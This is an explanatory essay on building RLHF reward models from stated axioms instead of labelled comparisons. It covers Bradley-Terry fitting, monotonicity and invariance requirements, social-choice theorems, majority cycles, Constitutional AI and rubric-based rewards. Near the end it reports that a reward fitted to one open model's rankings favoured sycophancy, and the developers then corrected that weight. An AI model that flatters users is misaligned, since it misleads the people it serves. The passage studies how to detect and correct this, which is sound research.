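# Deriving reward functions from stated axioms instead of labelled examples

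## Reward models, axioms and kinds of guarantee

A reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt, and developers use it as a training target for AI systems. The system being trained, called the policy, assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and training shifts probability towards responses that score well. Most reward models are produced through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, developers train a neural network to predict their choices, and they then train the policy using the network's scores. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now one of several stages of training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) discusses it alongside supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program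 can check.

The usual argument for learning a reward function from examples is that people recognise good behaviour more easily than they define it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, call these judgments "virtually impossible to capture in formal terms". That seems right for good behaviour as a whole, but parts of it are easy to write down. A developer may know before seeing any data that making a response safer, and changing nothing else, should never lower its score, or that padding should not raise it. An axiom is a requirement of this kind, stated in advance, that a reward function or the rule that produces it must satisfy in every case. Because an axiom covers every pair of responses it applies to, including pairs no annotator will ever see, while a label covers only one, it is worth asking how far axioms could replace labels.

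### From comparisons to scores

The raw material of RLHF is a set of comparisons, in each of which an annotator reads a prompt x and two responses and picks the better one. For InstructGPT, the 2022 system that set the standard recipe, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this stage, by Lambert's account. To turn choices into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of preferring a to b depends on the gap between their scores:

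P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most likely, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over all comparisons in which a beat b:

loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

When the two scores are equal, the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If a's score is higher by 1, the loss falls to 0.31, and if it is higher by 3, the loss falls to 0.05. If a's score is lower by 1, the loss rises to 1.31. The loss never reaches zero, so training still pushes the two scores apart when the model already ranks them correctly.

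The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. The zero of the scale therefore has no meaning, and a score of 2 on one prompt can't be compared with a score of 2 on another. A requirement such as "unsafe responses get a negative reward" needs a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone cannot supply.

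The network that computes r has two parts. A pretrained language model turns the prompt and response into an embedding, a long vector of numbers, and a scoring layer turns that vector into a single score. In the simplest case the scoring layer is linear: it multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. For InstructGPT, OpenAI replaced the layer that normally predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). *OR Else* (2026) gives a small example with a slightly more complex scoring part. A frozen language model with about a billion parameters produces a vector of 2,048 numbers, and a head with 512 hidden units and roughly a million trainable weights scores it. After three passes over 8,000 comparisons, the model ordered 60–61% of those same pairs correctly, compared with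 50% for random guessing. Larger reward models do better, but the example shows that a reward model can disagree with many of its training labels even though it is trained to fit them as well as possible overall.

The reward model uses the same weights to score every response, so correcting the score of one response changes the scores of others. As a result, ordinary training can rank a response below one that every annotator liked less. Information about safety is spread over many of the embedding's numbers, none of them labelled "safety", so a requirement that reward rise with safety can't be imposed until someone supplies safety as a separate input.

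### From scores to a policy

Training then raises the expected score of the policy's responses, less a penalty for drifting from the model it started from:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here π is the policy and π_base is the starting model, usually a language model after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) justify the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization* by arguing that a reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, and that without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

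For a single prompt the best policy has an exact formula. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another must gain nothing. That condition holds only if r(x, y) − (1/β) · log(π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)) comes to the same value for every response y, and solving for π gives

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Halpern and colleagues call β the tilt strength, and a larger β shifts the policy further towards high rewards. Rafailov and colleagues write exp(r / β) instead, because their β multiplies the penalty for departing from the reference policy. A larger β in their notation therefore has the opposite effect and keeps the policy closer to the reference.

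Suppose the starting model gives response a a probability of 1% and response b 60%, and a's reward is higher by 0.1. With β = 10, the formula improves the odds of a against b from 1 to 60 to about 1 to 22. With β = 50, it multiplies the odds by e^5, about 148, so a becomes about two and a half times as likely as b. A higher reward therefore guarantees that a response's odds improve against responses with lower rewards, but not that the policy will produce it more often than those responses. Real training also only approximates the formula.

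Rafailov and colleagues also solved the formula for the reward, which gives (1/β) · log(π / π_base) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The second term cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, so one can fit the policy directly to comparisons, without a separate reward model. This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). One can apply the same axioms to the implicit reward of the policy it produces.

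### Four responses and three requirements

A small example will serve to try out the methods. Four responses to the same prompt have the following scores:

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 100 words |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 100 words |
| C | 0.8 | 0.9 | 300 words |
| D | 0.7 | 0.8 | 300 words |

The developer has three requirements. Reward must rise with safety and with helpfulness, safety must come first, and length must not count.

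Simple ways of building a reward quickly violate these. Adding safety and helpfulness with equal weight gives A a reward of 1.3 and B a reward of 1.7, so the less safe response wins. With β = 5, the policy formula multiplies B's odds against A by about 7. Learning from people's choices is also risky, since annotators may favour C over B merely because C is longer. Lambert lists length bias among the known problems of RLHF.

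A similar set-up is used in practice. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI's safe-completion training gives each response to a safety-related prompt a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and computes the reward from the two. A response with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one gets little. But models produce both scores, so any error in a score affects the reward, and an axiom about how the reward should depend on safety cannot correct a wrong safety score.

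### The axioms

Feature monotonicity is the requirement that raising a chosen input, with all else fixed, never lowers the reward. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, give the standard form: if u ≤ v, then f(…, u, …) ≤ f(…, v, …), where u and v are two values of that input. This definition is weak, because a reward that ignores safety satisfies it, and so does one that gives every response the same score. A developer who wants the reward to rise, as in the example, has to require a strict inequality or rely on the labels to make it rise.

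Priority ordering, also known as lexicographic ordering, is much more demanding. A lower-ranked objective counts only when the higher-ranked ones tie. If safety ranks first, a lead of 0.001 in safety outweighs any lead in helpfulness, so the developer needs to be able to trust the safety score to three decimal places.

Invariance means that the reward stays the same when a response changes in a specified, irrelevant way, such as rewording. The change can be hard to specify. Tripling the length of a text also changes other things about it, so a developer who wants the reward to ignore length has to define what counts as the same response at another length. In the example, this is settled by assumption, since the table lists B and C as equally safe and equally helpful.

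Unanimity requires that if every voter prefers a to b, then a must get the higher reward. The voters may be annotators or written principles, each of which ranks the responses. Halpern and colleagues do not expect real annotators to agree perfectly very often, but they study the axiom because a method that violates it ignores the strongest possible consensus.

### What an axiom can constrain

These requirements do not all apply to the same object, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as if they did. Feature monotonicity, priority ordering and invariance constrain the reward function itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, a method of safety training, worked in just this way. They gave each response a helpfulness score H and a safety score S, both between −1 and 1, with S above zero for safe responses, and then wrote down what the reward R must do. Every safe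 response must outscore every unsafe one. Helpfulness must raise the reward of a safe response and lower that of an unsafe one, since a helpful answer to a dangerous request does more damage. And when one of the scores stays fixed at a suitable value, differences in R must equal differences in the other score. Assuming that the effect of helpfulness depends only on safety, they derived a family of formulas, the simplest of which is

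R = S · H + 2S

The safety condition holds because R equals S · (H + 2) and H + 2 is never below 1, so R is positive for every safe response and negative for every unsafe one. However, R does not give safety full priority. A response with S = 0.7 and H = 0 scores 1.4, while a less safe one with S = 0.5 and H = 1 scores 1.5.

Unanimity constrains the rule that turns many judgments into one reward, so checking it requires knowing the voters' preferences as well as the finished reward function. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, took it from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, where it is also called Pareto optimality. They paired it with pairwise majority consistency, which requires the reward to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists. This second axiom does not apply in a Condorcet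 cycle, where majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, because no single ranking agrees with them all. Ge and colleagues also waive it when no setting of the model's weights could produce the ranking.

An axiom may instead govern how training responds to new data. Training monotonicity requires that if the model is retrained with one more comparison in which a beats b, a's score must not fall relative to b's. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, call this the pairwise version and distinguish it from an individual version, in which a's own score must not fall and b's must not rise. The pairwise version allows both scores to fall, provided that b's falls at least as far. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) gives a demanding definition of the individual version, in which an edit to the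 data that favours a may never lower a's score. Feature monotonicity does not guarantee training monotonicity, because a reward can rise with safety on every input and still come from a training procedure that lowers a relative to b after a comparison favouring a is added.

Axioms can also apply to the policy, for example as a cap on the average harm of its responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) imposes such a cap. Requirements arguably matter most for the policy, because users interact with the policy and never with the reward model. Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model's good properties may not carry over to the policy trained on it.

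Most methods in this field constrain or supplement labels, and few remove them. Ge and colleagues take human rankings as their input. Bareilles and colleagues study what happens when comparisons arrive. Chittepu and colleagues need two sets of labels, one for helpfulness and one for harm, while ordinary RLHF needs one. Zhang and colleagues come closest to removing labels, because the model in training rates its own responses, but they started from instruction-trained models, which already relied on human judgment. Cost is a strong reason to keep trying to replace human labels. Lambert puts the cost of a single human comparison at a dollar or more and one from an AI model at under a cent, but he finds that AI feedback has not fully replaced human data.

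### How strong a guarantee can be

A developer who has settled on an axiom still has to choose how firmly to enforce it. There are four levels, from strongest to weakest:

1. A guarantee by construction means that the form of the model makes a violation impossible whatever the training data, as when a network has only non-negative weights and non-decreasing activation functions and so can never lower its output when an input rises.
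2. A certified guarantee means that a computation has proved a trained model free of violations in a stated range of inputs.
3. A statistical guarantee is a bound on violations that holds with a stated probability for inputs drawn like the test data.
4. A penalty is a term in the training loss that discourages violations without excluding them.

Stronger guarantees have traditionally limited what a model can express. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) makes this objection to older monotone networks, which secured monotonicity by shrinking the set of functions that the network could learn. Later work has partly answered the objection. Sartor and colleagues proved that networks with constrained weights and suitable activation functions can approximate any monotone function. In *CAffNet*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a layer that enforces linear inequalities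 on a network's output for all inputs while preserving its ability to approximate functions in general. Building an axiom into a model still requires someone to state it in a form that the method can enforce, over inputs that the model receives.

Certification doesn't restrict the network's architecture, but it takes extra computing time. The procedure in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) trains an ordinary network with a penalty for violating monotonicity, runs a verifier, and repeats with a larger penalty until the verifier finds no violation. Sartor and colleagues warn that such checks can require a prohibitive amount of computation.

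A statistical guarantee avoids that burden because it needs only samples. Chittepu and colleagues hold back part of their prompts, compute an upper confidence bound on the policy's average harm, and return "No Solution Found" if the bound is too high. The developer chooses the acceptable probability of error. Because the bound concerns an average, individual harmful responses remain possible, and it no longer applies if users send prompts unlike those in the test. A statistical bound on a reward model is even easier to invalidate, because policy training changes which responses the reward model scores. Chittepu and colleagues avoid this problem by testing the trained policy.

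Penalties add little computation and work with any network, which probably explains their popularity. They usually act only on the training examples, and Sartor and colleagues note that the property then tends not to extend to unfamiliar inputs. This weakness matters for a reward model because a policy trained to maximise reward tends to move towards responses that the training data did not cover.

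## What axioms settle without labels, and when they conflict

The four responses A to D form six pairs. A developer relying on preference data would need a label for each pair, but the three requirements can settle some or all of them in advance.

Monotonicity settles only one pair. It applies only when length stays the same, so it can compare only A with B and C with D. C is both safer and more helpful than D, so C must score higher. A is safer than B but less helpful, so monotonicity doesn't rank them. Length invariance settles two more pairs. B and C differ only in length, so they must tie, and since C beats D, B must too. The remaining three pairs all involve A, which is the safest response and the least helpful. Putting safety first ranks A higher in all three.

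| Pair | Monotonicity at fixed length | With length invariance | With safety first |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | C | C | C |
| B and C | open | tie | tie |
| B and D | open | B | B |
| A and B | open | open | A |
| A and C | open | open | A |
| A and D | open | open | A |

Safety first settles the most comparisons, but a developer who distrusts the safety score could drop that axiom and pay annotators to compare A with B instead. If they prefer A, that one label completes the ranking, because B ties with C and beats D, so A must also beat both. If they prefer B, the developer needs a second label comparing A with D. The other two axioms still cut the number of labels from six to one or two.

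Monotonicity settles fewer pairs as the number of scores grows. If each response has k independent scores and there are no ties, the probability that one of two responses wins on every score is 2 · (1/2)^k, which is 1/2 for two scores, 1/16 for five and 1/512 for ten. When scores trade off against each other, as safety and helpfulness can, monotonicity settles even fewer pairs.

### The same ranking, different policies

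Even a complete ranking leaves the spacing of the rewards open. Fix A's reward at 1 and D's at 0. B and C can then have any reward m between 0 and 1 without violating a requirement, but the choice of m has a large effect on the policy. If the starting model gives each response a probability of 25% and β is 5, the policy formula gives these results:

| Reward of B and C | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
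| m = 0.9 | 45% | 27% | 27% | 0.3% |
| m = 0.1 | 97% | 1% | 1% | 0.7% |

Halpern and colleagues warn that policy training can therefore magnify errors that looked minor in the reward model.

Ordinary training takes the spacing between rewards from labels. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1 means that 73% of choices favour the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 means that 95% do. The gap therefore measures how consistently people choose a response, not how much better it is. For example, nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, but people may disagree about whether an answer is dangerous.

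### Spacing from gambles

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get the spacing from another kind of judgment, preferences over gambles. A gamble gives each of several outcomes a probability, so a policy is itself a gamble over responses. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the four axioms that such preferences must satisfy:

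- **Completeness:** of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** mixing X and Y in the same proportion with a third gamble does not change which of them is better.
- **Continuity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

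Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the preferred gamble always has the higher expected utility.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain where the numbers come from, and their method also works for the four responses. A is the best response and D the worst. The developer looks for the probability p at which a gamble that yields A with probability p, and D otherwise, is as good as B for certain. That p is B's utility, and it supplies the missing m. The developer can then find the expected utility of any gamble that includes B by replacing B with its equivalent gamble between A and D. If p is 0.9, a 50–50 gamble between B and D is as good as a 45% chance of A with D otherwise, and 0.45 is the average of B's utility, 0.9, and D's, 0.

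The method still needs labels, but of a different kind. For n responses it needs n − 2 probabilities, far fewer than the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairwise comparisons, but each probability is harder to give than a simple comparison. The theorem also doesn't fix the zero or the unit of the reward scale. The choice of zero doesn't affect the policy formula, but the choice of unit does, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. The developer therefore still has to decide how strongly the rewards should influence the policy.

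Independence is the axiom that critics most often reject. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025), a computer-checked proof of the theorem, cites the Allais paradox against it. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Within each problem, both options share an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is $1 million in the first problem and nothing in the second. The problems are otherwise identical, so independence requires the same choice in both. Continuity is a particular problem for developers, because a strict priority violates it and may therefore be impossible to represent with a numerical score.

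### Weighted sums

A reward often has to combine several sets of preferences, which may come from annotators, written principles or objectives such as safety and helpfulness. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that the combined utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant, if three conditions hold. Each individual's preferences over gambles must satisfy the four axioms, the combined preferences must satisfy them too, and the combined preferences must rank two gambles equally whenever every individual is indifferent between them. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes a mistake in Harsanyi's original proof, but later authors have proved the theorem in several ways.

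Harsanyi's theorem does not fix the weights, and as stated it even allows negative ones. Making them positive requires the further premise that a gamble is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Making them equal requires a principle of impartiality and a way to compare different people's utilities. In the running example, treating safety and helpfulness as the individuals gives the reward w · safety + helpfulness, with w above zero. A ranks first if w is above 5, below B and C but above D if w is between 2 and 5, and last if w is below 2. His premises are compatible with all three rankings.

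Researchers nevertheless use the theorem to justify adding up preferences. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites it to support learning a reward that sums users' utilities, but concedes that those utilities concern fixed outcomes and not gambles. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that the theorem also assumes that everyone holds the same beliefs about how likely the outcomes are.

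Apart from independence, critics most often dispute the premise about indifference. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's derivation shows how much depends on it. They compare two gambles for two people, Ann and Bob. In the matched gamble, a coin toss decides whether both get a fruit they like or both get a coconut, which neither likes. In the split gamble, the coin decides which of them gets a fruit they like and which gets a coconut. Each person has the same chances in both gambles, so the premise implies that the gambles are equally good. Several philosophers accept the premise for outcomes that are certain but reject it for gambles.

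A developer may have good reason to reject it too. If safety and helpfulness replace Ann and Bob, the matched gamble yields a response that is either safe and helpful or unsafe and unhelpful, and the split gamble yields one that is either safe and unhelpful or unsafe and helpful. Anyone who thinks skilful help with a dangerous request makes things worse will prefer the matched gamble. With scores of 1 and −1, the STAIR formula R = S · H + 2S averages 1 for the matched gamble and −1 for the split one, whereas any weighted sum gives both the same average. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a weighted sum when the value of one objective depends on another.

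### Rewards over time

Reinforcement learning evaluates a system that acts over a series of steps by adding up a reward for each step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of such rewards. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as a preference over gambles whose outcomes are histories (sequences of observations and actions).

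The four axioms already give every history a utility, and the reward for a step can simply be the utility it adds. But that reward may depend on everything that came before. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that placing the same step t before two histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if utility has the form

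u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where h is any history and r(t) is the reward for the step.

Because γ(t) is never negative, an earlier step can weaken a preference about what follows but cannot reverse it. Some sensible goals break this rule. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to ask one clarifying question before it answers. A question followed by an answer is better than an answer alone. But if another question comes before both options, the order reverses, because asking two questions is worse than asking one. The reward can still express this goal if its input includes the number of questions so far. A reward model for chat can take the whole conversation as its prompt, so the fifth axiom matters less there than the other four.

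Constraints are a more serious problem. Suppose the goal is to be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm at or below 10%. Policy X has a helpfulness of 0.9 and causes harm in 20% of cases. Policy Y has a helpfulness of 0.5 and causes none. X breaks the limit, so Y is better. If half of each policy's responses are replaced with refusals that neither help nor harm, X's harm falls to 10% and its helpfulness to 0.45, while Y's helpfulness falls to 0.25. Both policies then meet the limit, and X is better. The independence axiom rules out this reversal, so no reward function can represent the goal through its expected value. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which a constraint breaks continuity.

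### When majorities form a cycle

These theorems leave a developer with too many possible rewards. Requirements can also conflict, so that no reward satisfies them all. Suppose three annotators rank A, B and D, each by a simple rule:

| Annotator | Rule | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety first | A, B, D |
| 2 | Helpfulness first | B, D, A |
| 3 | Length first, then safety | D, A, B |

Each annotator is consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to D, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer D to A. No reward can agree with every majority, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(D) > r(A).

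A cleverer voting rule can't avoid every such problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn individual rankings into a collective one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists his five conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties.
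- **Weak Pareto:** the rule respects unanimity.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no one person's strict preferences always prevail.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how the rule ranks two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five axioms. His theorem is consistent with Harsanyi's because Arrow's rules take only rankings as input, while Harsanyi's theorem uses preferences over gambles, which also carry information about how strong the preferences are.

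Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputed condition. Under it, the collective ranking of Bush and Gore in the 2000 US presidential election could not have depended on what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot. Bradley-Terry training violates this condition. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the score each response can receive, it ranks responses by their average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. The order of two responses can therefore depend on which others are in the pool.

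Another solution is to restrict the rankings that voters may submit, which axioms can help do. If all three annotators ignored length and followed monotonicity, each would rank B above D, leaving only the rankings A-B-D, B-A-D and B-D-A. These preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed along a line, here A, B, D, so that each voter likes them less the further they lie from that voter's favourite in either direction. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting always yields a ranking when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. But if none of three responses beats another on every score, monotonicity excludes no ranking and cycles can occur again.

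### How common cycles are

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair of responses is exactly tied, some reward ranks every pair as the majority does if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. They also tested three responses, which have six possible rankings, by choosing at random what share of annotators held each ranking. About 6% of the resulting populations had a cycle.

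The risk grows with the number of responses. If at least three annotators each draw a ranking at random, the probability of at least one cycle among n responses is at least

1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂ · n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. This holds when all rankings are equally likely. It also holds when some responses tend to rank higher than others, provided that the weights behind this tendency stay within fixed bounds.

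The result is less alarming than it sounds. When many responses have weights within fixed bounds, many must be almost equally popular, so majorities between them can easily go either way. A single cycle among thousands of responses rules out a perfect reward but may do little harm, so a developer also needs to know how much harm the cycles do.

### What the embedding hides

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, measure that cost. (They describe Liu and colleagues' result as one about a growing pool of annotators, but it is the number of responses that grows.) They compare a reward model with an ideal predictor that knows what share of annotators prefers each response in every pair. The model's excess loss is the amount by which its Bradley-Terry loss exceeds the ideal predictor's, and it splits exactly into two terms:

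excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

Embedding loss arises when different responses have the same embedding and so must get the same score. It is the average KL divergence between the true share for a pair and the average share over all pairs with the same embeddings. Agreement cost is the average KL divergence between that average share and the model's prediction. It stays above zero when no set of scores can reproduce the average shares, such as when they form a cycle.

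Dong and colleagues illustrate this with three responses described by the bits 10, 01 and 11. Two-thirds of annotators prefer 10 to 01, two-thirds prefer 01 to 11, and two-thirds prefer 11 to 10. If the embedding keeps only the first bit, 10 and 11 get the same score, so the model predicts a 50% chance that an annotator prefers 10 to 11, when the true share is a third. If it keeps both bits, the model can tell all three responses apart but still can't match all three preferences. Each two-thirds majority requires a reward gap of log 2, so the three gaps would add up to about 2.08, but the gaps around any closed loop must add up to zero.

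A richer embedding therefore lowers the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost, and Dong and colleagues conclude that an embedding can be too rich as well as too poor. Their example gives some reason to doubt this, because with either embedding the best reward gives all three responses the same score, and the excess loss is about 0.057 per comparison. Adding the second bit only moves that loss from the embedding term to the agreement term. More generally, if a richer embedding keeps every distinction the poorer one made, and the scoring layer can be any function, every earlier reward is still available, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. A richer embedding can do harm only if training misses the best reward, for example because data are limited, or if something else restricts the scores.

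In the experiments, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the number of embedding dimensions grew. This happened on synthetic data, joke ratings from the Jester dataset, sushi rankings and MT-Bench, a collection of human judgments of chatbot dialogues. On the first three, total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. Dong and colleagues say only that this "may be" the case for MT-Bench, the only one with chatbot responses. In a further test on synthetic data, they alternated for ten rounds between fitting the reward and shifting the responses towards high scores, and total excess loss increased. Training the embedding and the reward together may therefore not find a good balance by itself.

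An invariance axiom that requires B and C to tie removes the distinction between them by design. This hides any cycle that depends on telling them apart, but adds embedding loss whenever annotators prefer C because it is longer.

### Checking for conflicts before training

A developer can test whether a set of requirements is consistent before training anything:

1. Choose a set of responses and list every ordering that the requirements impose on them.
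2. Merge responses that must tie. If a chain of "at least as high" requirements leads back to its starting point, the responses in it must tie too.
3. Remove any response that no remaining response has to outscore, and repeat.

If the process removes every response, the requirements are consistent, and giving lower scores to responses removed later satisfies them. The requirements contradict each other if a merged group contains two responses that must not tie, or if the process stops before removing every response.

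In the running example, B and C merge, and the developer can remove A, then the merged pair, then D. If the developer also wants the reward to follow the majority of the three annotators above, the majority puts D above A, while the safety-first requirement puts A above D. The developer then can't remove anything and has to give up one of the two requirements.

Liu and colleagues also proved that any cycle of majorities contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough when every pair has a strict majority. A list of requirements usually leaves some pairs unranked. It can then contain a cycle of four or more responses but no cycle of three, so the developer has to look for cycles of every length. If there are none, some reward satisfies the requirements on the listed responses. The developer needs a separate test to find out whether a linear scoring layer can produce that reward.

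## Building a reward from written principles

The consistency check works on requirements like "B must outscore D", but most principles that developers write don't rank specific responses. To apply "Be truthful", a person or a model must first decide which of two responses is more truthful. To avoid asking annotators about each pair, developers can either generate comparisons from the principle and train an ordinary reward model on them, or have a language model score each response against the principle and compute the reward from the scores.

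### Comparisons made to order

Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, generated comparisons for long answers. They started from 905,000 questions on Stack Exchange, a group of sites where users vote on each other's answers, and treated the answer with more upvotes as the better one. They then added five axioms, each with a recipe for making pairs in which one answer should be better:

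| Axiom | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | An answer to the question | An answer to a related question |
| Groundedness | ChatGPT's answer, written with search results | ChatGPT's answer, written without them |
| Truthfulness | ChatGPT's answer | The same kind of answer with its facts falsified |
| Relevant grounding | An answer based on relevant passages | An answer based only on irrelevant passages |
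| Thoroughness | A merger of the two most upvoted answers | An answer with fewer upvotes than either |

The recipes are designed to keep the model from relying on shortcuts such as writing quality. Most of the off-topic answers are popular ones, so they tend to be well written, and the model has to check whether they address the question. To make the false answers, ChatGPT split a good answer into claims, corrupted each one and recombined them into fluent text.

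For training, Rosset and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry loss with a margin loss. If a is the preferred answer,

loss = max(0, λ − (r(x, a) − r(x, b)))

which falls to zero once a leads by λ. For two human answers, λ is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their upvotes, so an answer with 100 upvotes should lead one with 10 by 1. For generated pairs λ is always 0.25. The axioms therefore supply only the order of the answers, and the spacing comes from votes or from a constant that the developers chose.

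The finished model had about 220 million parameters, small even for 2023. On pairs of answers to 500 difficult research questions, it agreed with the majority of human annotators 66.8% of the time, against 65.4% for GPT-4. That lead is doubtful because GPT-4 rated 8.9% of the pairs as ties. If those ties count as disagreements, breaking them at random would raise GPT-4's agreement to about 70%. The comparison with upvotes is more convincing. A model of the same size trained on upvotes alone agreed with annotators only 38.3% of the time, worse than guessing, so the generated pairs added something the votes lacked.

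Rosset and colleagues still used human judgment to filter the data. They asked annotators about samples of each kind of pair and dropped any kind where fewer than 70% of choices matched the axiom. The basic groundedness pair failed, with 57%. ChatGPT could often answer well without the search results, so the recipe did not reliably produce a better answer and a worse one.

Constitutional AI works on a larger scale and lets a language model judge the pairs. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, began with a model trained only to be helpful, which criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers using roughly ten written principles. They fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers, then had it produce pairs of responses to harmful prompts. A language model picked the better response in each pair according to one of the principles. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model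 on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness, so the language model's choices replaced human labels only for harm. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for both. Anthropic still works at least partly this way. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses its latest constitution directly in training, including to rank responses. Principles that rank responses can also serve as the voters in the unanimity axiom.

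### Scoring responses against a rubric

A reward model trained on such comparisons is as opaque as any other. A developer who wants to see what the reward favours can use a rubric, a list of criteria such as "gives no dangerous instructions". A language model acts as judge and scores the response on each criterion, for example by the gap between its log-probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" when the question is whether the response meets the criterion. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the scores:

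r = w₁ · s₁ + w₂ · s₂ + … + w_K · s_K

Here s_k is the score on criterion k and w_k its weight, which is negative for faults.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built such a reward from Claude's constitution. With the help of Claude Opus 4.7, they turned the document into 329 criteria. Each criterion had to describe a single behaviour, and a higher score had to mean more of it. Feedback to users needed two criteria, one for excessive harshness and one for excessive softness, because the ideal on a single scale would lie in the middle, and a weighted sum cannot favour a middle score. Some behaviours, such as sycophancy, cannot be detected from the response alone. To score sycophancy, the judge compares the response with a new response to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checks whether the substance has changed.

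Gaebler and colleagues used 89 of the criteria, mostly those that varied in their experiments, and fitted the weights rather than setting them by hand. Three open models each ranked candidate responses with the constitution as a guide, and a fitting procedure found the weights that best reproduced each model's rankings. For one of them, Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although under the constitution Claude should avoid it. A single weight is hard to interpret when the scores are correlated, but this reward does increase with sycophancy when the other scores are held fixed. The problem would have been invisible in an ordinary reward model, but here the developers could change the weight. The models they then trained were much less swayed by whether a user claimed to like a text.

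They also fitted a version in which desirable behaviours can't have negative weights and undesirable ones can't have positive weights. This guarantees feature monotonicity, with the criterion scores as the features. Fitting to the data determines how much each criterion counts but can't reverse its direction. A monotone network could enforce the same constraint with a more flexible formula than a sum.

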